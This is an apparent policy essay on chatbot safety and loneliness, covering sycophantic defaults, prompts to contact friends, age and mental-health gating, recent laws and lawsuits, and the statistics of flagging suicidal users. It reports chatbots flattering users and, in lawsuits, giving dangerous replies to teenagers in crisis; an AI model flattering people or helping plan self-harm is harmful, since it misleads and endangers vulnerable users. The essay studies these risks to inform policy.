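A less agreeable default may have a commercial cost, because more than half of the people who tried three styles preferred the sycophantic one. The feeling of being understood, which they liked, is closely tied to the risk. In a mediation analysis by Ibrahim and colleagues, it accounted for 59% of the sycophantic version's effect on whom people wanted to ask for advice. Users who miss that feeling might change the setting or move to a competitor, so a trial of a less agreeable default should also follow the people who leave.

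### Prompts to contact people

When a user describes a problem, a chatbot could ask whether they have told a friend, or help them write the message. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had worked to reduce replies that encourage emotional reliance and to have ChatGPT support users' relationships with other people. The laws in California and New York require referrals only in a crisis, and to professional services rather than friends. China's rules go further. Companies must encourage users in extreme emotional states to seek help, and must contact a guardian or emergency contact if someone's life is in danger.

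Zhao and colleagues recommend this kind of design in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*. They think giving up AI completely is neither practical nor desirable for most people, and suggest that assistants should actively support contact with others. In their experiment, people who gave up AI saw others more often, which makes the idea plausible, but the experiment did not test any prompts.

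The nearest evidence comes from the app Flourish, whose users became slightly less lonely than students on the waiting list. But the app also offered mood tracking and conversation, so its suggestions, such as complimenting a friend, may not have caused the difference. Such suggestions might also work worst for people with nobody to contact. Hu found that feeling supported by AI predicted less loneliness only among students who had strong support from family and friends. For an isolated person, a suggestion to call someone could be as painful as a reminder that the chatbot isn't human, and an introduction to a local group might be more useful.

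### Memory and messages that the chatbot sends first

A chatbot with memory can ask how yesterday's job interview went, which could make conversations more satisfying. Nicholas Epley, a behavioral scientist at the University of Chicago, suggested to Fortune (2026) that talking to AI is less fulfilling because it doesn't know a person as another human would. Memory could also make a chatbot harder to give up. In the British trial, memory made little difference to most outcomes. Ibrahim and colleagues erased the chat history after every conversation, and people still felt more understood by the sycophantic and neutral chatbots as the weeks passed. Turning memory off by default would therefore probably not prevent attachment, at least in the first month. Companions that remember several years of someone's life may be different.

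Proactive messages, such as a notification that a character misses the user, are a more obvious way to increase use. The June 2026 version of Adam's Law included limits on push notifications for children that only a parent could change, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. But notifications can also be part of treatment, as with Therabot. Its benefit lasted after the daily prompts stopped, so people may need prompts only at first. A sensible trial would compare no messages, practical reminders and messages that express affection, because banning all notifications could remove useful reminders along with manipulative messages.

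### Whether one setting should apply to everyone

If a default applies to everyone, companies don't have to give users a depression questionnaire or guess their state of mind from their messages, and nobody has to admit to being lonely. The experiments also give no good reason to protect only vulnerable people. Daily personal conversations made people in the French trial lonelier on average, and giving up AI made American users slightly less lonely, even though neither trial selected people for their symptoms. No trial has reliably shown that one group is harmed more than others.

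Small average effects can also matter across a large population. Suppose loneliness follows a bell curve and 6.7% of people are above a threshold for severe loneliness. If AI use made everyone 0.10 SD lonelier, about the size of the effect in the American experiment, that share would rise to 8.1%, which is 14 more people in every 1,000.

But that experiment removed all AI use, and a reminder would remove much less. If a reminder reduced use by a tenth and the effect shrank in proportion, loneliness would fall by 0.01 SD, and a trial would need more than 300,000 people to detect the benefit. The reminder would still interrupt everyone, including people who find brief relief in a conversation or whose depression improves with a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano found no overall harm from three weeks of Replika use that a time limit could have prevented, although their trial was too small to rule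 out modest harm.

Letting people turn a default off protects some of these benefits, but those who depend most on a chatbot may be the first to turn it off. A mandatory setting avoids that problem, but if the setting is a mistake, users will find it harder to avoid. This is a reason to be much more cautious about fixed time limits than about reducing flattery. Reducing flattery has been studied in a randomized trial, and it takes little away from people who want to keep talking.

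From January 2027, Washington law requires companion apps to show adults a notice every three hours, which California does not require for most adults. Researchers could study the effect of these notices by surveying companion-app users in both states before and after the change, and checking whether lonelier users responded differently. The comparison would fail if companies showed the same notices in every state.

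## Restricting access by age or by mental-health risk

Age gating limits access or features for younger users, and risk gating does the same for people who show signs of mental-health risk, such as a high depression score or a message about suicide. Companies and legislators have focused mainly on age, and have responded more to deaths and lawsuits than to research.

### Bans, teen versions and forbidden features

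In October 2025, Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by late November, though they could still make stories and videos with its characters. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators.

OpenAI has kept its younger users but gives them a different version of ChatGPT. In January 2026, the company said ChatGPT would estimate whether an account probably belonged to someone under 18 (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). The signals include the times of day when people use ChatGPT, the age of the account and the age they gave at sign-up (The Decoder, *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*). Since August, OpenAI has automatically placed users who seem to be minors in the separate version, which should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings (OpenAI, *Introducing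 ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). Parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours and receive alerts in some high-risk situations.

Behavior is an imperfect guide to age, since a nurse who works nights may be active at the same hours as a student. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that a new prediction can move an adult's account into the teen version until the person proves their age. Proving it may require a selfie, according to Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026).

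A bill in the US Congress, the GUARD Act, would ban minors from AI companions. The amended text, the US Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), would require companies to freeze existing companion accounts until users proved they were adults, and typing in a birth date would not be enough. A company that knowingly or recklessly offered a chatbot that induced minors to harm themselves could be fined up to $250,000 per offense.

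Medill (2026) reported that the bill distinguishes companions from chatbots such as ChatGPT, which minors could still use. But the bill defines a companion by its behavior. A chatbot is a companion if it simulates a lasting relationship or emotional interaction and also expresses persistent affection, discusses users' emotional disclosures, or poses as a character or sentient being. An assistant that behaved this way could fall under the ban.

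A New York law prohibits a dozen features when a companion chatbot talks to someone under 18 (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). The chatbot may not claim to have emotions or a real relationship with the child, use flattery, or encourage secrecy. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, told Levy that several categories are vague, which makes it hard to tell where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins. Providers must offer several ways to check age, including one that does not need government identification, and delete the age data afterwards (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

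The table also includes the House package that Stanciuc (2026) covers in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight* and the competing bills in Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

| Measure | Main approach | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban on companions for minors, with age verification | Committee approved it 22–0 in April; no Senate vote yet |
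| House package | Broader online safety rules for young people | House passed it 267–117 in June; not law |
| Four Senate bills | Limits on addictive design and chatbots | Committee approved them in August; not law |
| New York | Twelve forbidden features for minors | Signed in October; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| California | Risk assessments and independent audits, with time limits under Adam's Law | Signed in September |

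Federal bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse unless members reintroduce them. States have moved faster. The *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) listed chatbot laws in 15 states by August, and a later edition (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) counts nearly 126 bills in 37 states in 2026.

China requires a special mode for minors. In 2025, Australia's online safety regulator registered industry codes that, from March 2026, require companion chatbots to check users' ages before showing sexual or self-harm content. Italy's data protection authority fined the maker of Replika €5 million in 2025, partly for its lack of age checks.

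### Deaths and lawsuits

The parents of a 14-year-old boy sued Character.AI in late 2024 after he reportedly died by suicide following emotional conversations with one of its characters. *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie et al., 2026) cites the case as a reason for its diary study of role-play companions. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. By the end of that year, OpenAI faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm, according to *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users* (Panzer, 2026). *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports on a Colorado girl who started using chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

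Legislators have been open about this motive. Bereaved parents watched the committee vote on the GUARD Act (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law, she said there had been "too many tragic incidents" (Gioino, *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'*, 2026). The original GUARD Act opened with five findings about the dangers to children and cited no study for any of them.

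A lawsuit can reveal exactly what a chatbot wrote to someone in the weeks before their death. If the chatbot helped a teenager plan a suicide, the company should fix that regardless of the statistics. But this evidence cannot establish how many of the users who died would have died anyway, or how many users are alive because of a chatbot. Chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so some will die by suicide after talking to one even if chatbots prevent more deaths than they cause.

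### Whether chatbots harm minors more

There are good reasons to worry about adolescents. Nagata and colleagues note that about 62.5% of mental disorders begin before age 25, most often at around 14 and a half, and that adolescents' self-control is still developing while their emotional reactions are already strong. Adolescents may also be quicker to believe chatbots. But this early onset makes age a predictor of distress, with or without chatbots. Age would be a moderator only if the same use had a worse effect on a 15-year-old than on a 35-year-old.

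Researchers have not shown that a chatbot's behavior affects adolescents more than it affects adults. The American and British trials of ChatGPT, companion chatbots, warmth and agreement in chatbots, and breaks from AI recruited adults. Nagata and colleagues describe most of the evidence on adolescents as cross-sectional, meaning that researchers surveyed people only once. In one study they cite, adolescents took more risks when an on-screen character encouraged them to and fewer when it discouraged them. This suggests that a chatbot's behavior affects adolescents, but not that they are more susceptible than adults.

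The other evidence doesn't clearly show that AI harms young people more. Dependence on AI did not predict later depression in the Chinese panel of adolescents, though most of the chatbots they used predated ChatGPT. In the large American survey of adults, daily AI use was most strongly associated with depression at ages 45 to 64. Neither result shows that current AI companions are safe for a 13-year-old.

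A randomized trial could assign some adolescents and some adults to a less agreeable chatbot and test whether its effect differs by age. An age limit of 18 also creates a natural experiment, because people just under and just over 18 are similar except that only the older group can use the app. If loneliness changed abruptly at 18, access to the app would be a likely cause. Other things change at that age too, such as leaving school, so researchers would need to check whether the same change appeared in the years before the limit. The result would also apply only to people close to 18.

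### The case for and against a cutoff at 18

Legislators do not need proof that conversational AI harms some users more than others to protect minors. The law already treats children as less able to consent to risks, and a ban is easier to enforce than a judgment about each child. If a companion chatbot harms everyone slightly, a society might still decide to let only adults accept that harm.

Opponents object that the rule is too blunt. ITIF, a technology think tank, argues in *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026) that a blanket ban ignores the differences between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old, and even between two 16-year-olds. Another ITIF report, *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), recommends parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. But parental controls work best when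 parents are attentive, and an isolated teenager's parents may not be.

A ban would affect many teenagers. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) cites a survey of 1,060 American teenagers in which 72% had tried an AI companion and 12% had used one for emotional or mental health support. Under a ban, some of these users would presumably turn to friends or parents, and others to an AI assistant or an app that ignores the law. Whether a ban helps will depend largely on which of these is most common, and that is not yet known.

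Age checks affect adults too, because a company can't identify minors without checking everyone. EFF, a digital rights group, says the narrower GUARD Act still creates serious problems for privacy, online speech and parental choice. The bill limits what data companies may collect and forbids them to share or sell it. But a lonely adult who is embarrassed about having an AI partner may not want to link that account to a driving license, and would lose access by refusing.

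An age limit does not protect a depressed 30-year-old. Deng and colleagues therefore recommend sign-up protections based on users' vulnerability as well as their age. For example, an app might ask new users about depression, loneliness and social anxiety, then turn off some features for people with high scores. The symptom profiles in their study are too uncertain to determine which features to turn off.

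### How many people talk to ChatGPT about suicide

A company can also look for risk in what people write. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. Dataconomy's *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (2025) points out that this was over a million people a week, since ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time.

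OpenAI also estimates that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. The company warns that the figures could change materially as its methods improve, because small measurement differences have a large effect on such low percentages.

These figures do not show that ChatGPT makes people suicidal, because someone who already has suicidal thoughts may write about them to a chatbot, much as they might in a diary. The figures describe single weeks, so the share of users who have such a conversation at some point in a year must be higher.

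### How often a warning would be wrong

The value of a screening test depends on how common the condition is. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test leaves alone. The share of flags that are correct is:

sensitivity × prevalence / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The table shows what it would do among 100,000 users.

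| Share with the condition | People with it | Correct flags | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 4,500 | 67% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 900 | 4,950 | 15% |
| 0.15% | 150 | 135 | 4,993 | 2.6% |

The first row resembles screening users with a depression questionnaire at sign-up. Nearly a tenth of the American adults in the large telephone survey reached the usual PHQ-8 cutoff. The 67% is close to the share of high scorers in the original PHQ-9 study who had a depressive disorder.

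The last row uses OpenAI's figure for suicidal planning. Among 800 million weekly users, such a test would correctly flag about 1.1 million people, wrongly flag about 40 million and miss 120,000. The test would need a specificity of about 99.86% for half of its flags to be correct.

OpenAI's system is probably much more specific than the one in this example. If 0.15% is the share of users it flagged, it can't have wrongly flagged more than that, so its specificity must be at least 99.85%. A large share of its flags could still be wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the people at risk, but it does not report how many.

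Errors also accumulate when a company screens people every week. If each screening had a 5% chance of falsely flagging someone without the condition, and errors were independent from week to week, 93% of people without the condition would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. In reality, some people, such as novelists who write about suicide, would probably be falsely flagged repeatedly, so the errors would affect fewer people.

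### What should happen after a flag

Whether this many errors is acceptable depends on how the company responds to a flag. At a prevalence of 0.15%, the test in the example produces 37 false flags for each correct one, so a response is worthwhile only if it helps a person at risk at least 37 times as much as it harms someone flagged by mistake. Showing a helpline number could easily meet that standard, because it takes a few seconds to ignore. Closing every flagged account probably would not, and might also hurt the people at risk.

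OpenAI has mostly chosen to handle conversations with signs of acute distress differently instead of ending them. It began sending some of them to reasoning models, which take longer to work out a reply and apply its safety rules more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It also planned to let people name a trusted contact.

The evidence that this works comes only from ratings of the replies. In tests on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, clinicians found 52% fewer undesirable answers from an updated GPT-5 than from the older GPT-4o. An automated test on more than 1,000 difficult conversations rated 91% of the updated model's replies as following OpenAI's rules, up from 77% for the previous GPT-5. Clinicians agreed on whether a reply was acceptable in only 71% to 77% of cases, so there is often no settled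 standard for a good answer. OpenAI does not report whether users felt safer the next day or contacted anyone for help.

A safer mode protects users only if it switches on when they need it. OpenAI says in *Helping people when they need it most* that its software sometimes failed to block harmful content because it underestimated how severe the content was, and that its safeguards needed to become more reliable in long conversations. Someone who mentions suicide early in a long conversation might therefore get a careful reply at first and a dangerous one later. OpenAI has since added "safety summaries", which carry signs of risk from one conversation to the next.

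### Privacy, concealment and lost help

The summaries could keep ChatGPT from treating a crisis as over when someone opens a new chat, but they also leave OpenAI with a record of that crisis. A leaked record of suicidal thoughts could affect a job, a custody case or a relationship, while leaked proof that someone is over 18 would do little damage. OpenAI asked mental health specialists how long the model should consider this earlier context, a question that involves privacy as well as safety.

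People may stop answering honestly if they know that doing so will restrict their access. In the example, if half of the depressed people the questionnaire would have caught hid their symptoms, its sensitivity would fall from 90% to 45%. It would then miss more than half of depressed users, and at a prevalence of 10%, only half of its flags would be correct. Likewise, a teenager who expects ChatGPT to alert a parent may avoid mentioning self-harm, particularly if the parent is part of the problem.

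Restricting access by mental-health risk can also increase stigma. Barring adults from a romantic AI companion because they scored 12 on a depression scale treats them as less able to run their own lives than other adults. Some already see themselves that way, and many confide in a chatbot because they don't feel judged by it.

Risk gating also assumes that vulnerable people do worse with a chatbot than without one. A high depression score is a good reason to offer someone help, but it justifies removing access only if the chatbot harms people with that score. No trial has reliably shown such harm, and in trials of therapy chatbots, people with symptoms improved on average. A rule excluding everyone who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 would have kept out many of the people those chatbots are for.

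Restricting access might deny some people help. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and 3%, about 30 people, credited it with halting their suicidal thoughts. The survey dates from late 2021, before ChatGPT, when Replika was very different from today's companion apps. It covered only current users, so it may have missed people who quit because Replika upset them, and it could not include anyone who had died. It also had no comparison group. The survey therefore can't show that Replika saved more lives than it endangered. But if those 30 people were right about what helped them, an app that shut out suicidal users would have denied them that help.

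### Why the trials cannot settle rare, severe harm

Serious harm may be too rare for ordinary trials to detect. If none of the 1,000 chatbot users in a trial comes to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by a standard statistical rule (3 divided by the number of participants). At that rate, about 2.4 million of 800 million users would come to serious harm.

Detecting a change in the rate of a rare harm takes a very large trial. If 1 person in 10,000 has a suicidal crisis that needs emergency care in a given month, and a chatbot doubles that risk, a trial would need about 470,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A French trial of daily personal conversations, one of the largest so far, had 12,365 participants.

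A larger trial would not help if it excluded the people at risk, as the Wysa trial did. If the worst harm occurs when a suicidal person receives a dangerous reply, a trial without suicidal people will not detect that harm. It will also miss any benefit like the one the Replika users described.

These exclusions protect participants, and no ethics committee would let researchers leave a suicidal person with an unsafe chatbot. But researchers could compare two forms of help. A company could randomly assign people who mention suicide to see either a helpline number or the same number with an offer to help them write to a friend, then ask how they are the next day. More than a million people a week mention suicide to ChatGPT, enough for such a trial, though asking for consent during a crisis would be difficult. The Therabot trial, in which staff read every reply, shows that people with serious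 symptoms can take part under close supervision.

Even most trials like these would record too few deaths to study, so researchers will also need medical records. They could compare chatbot use among people who attempted suicide with use among similar patients who did not. People in distress may turn to chatbots more, so heavier use before an attempt would not prove that the chatbot contributed to it. It could help to check whether dangerous replies were more common in conversations before an attempt than in those where users were equally distressed but did not go on to attempt suicide.
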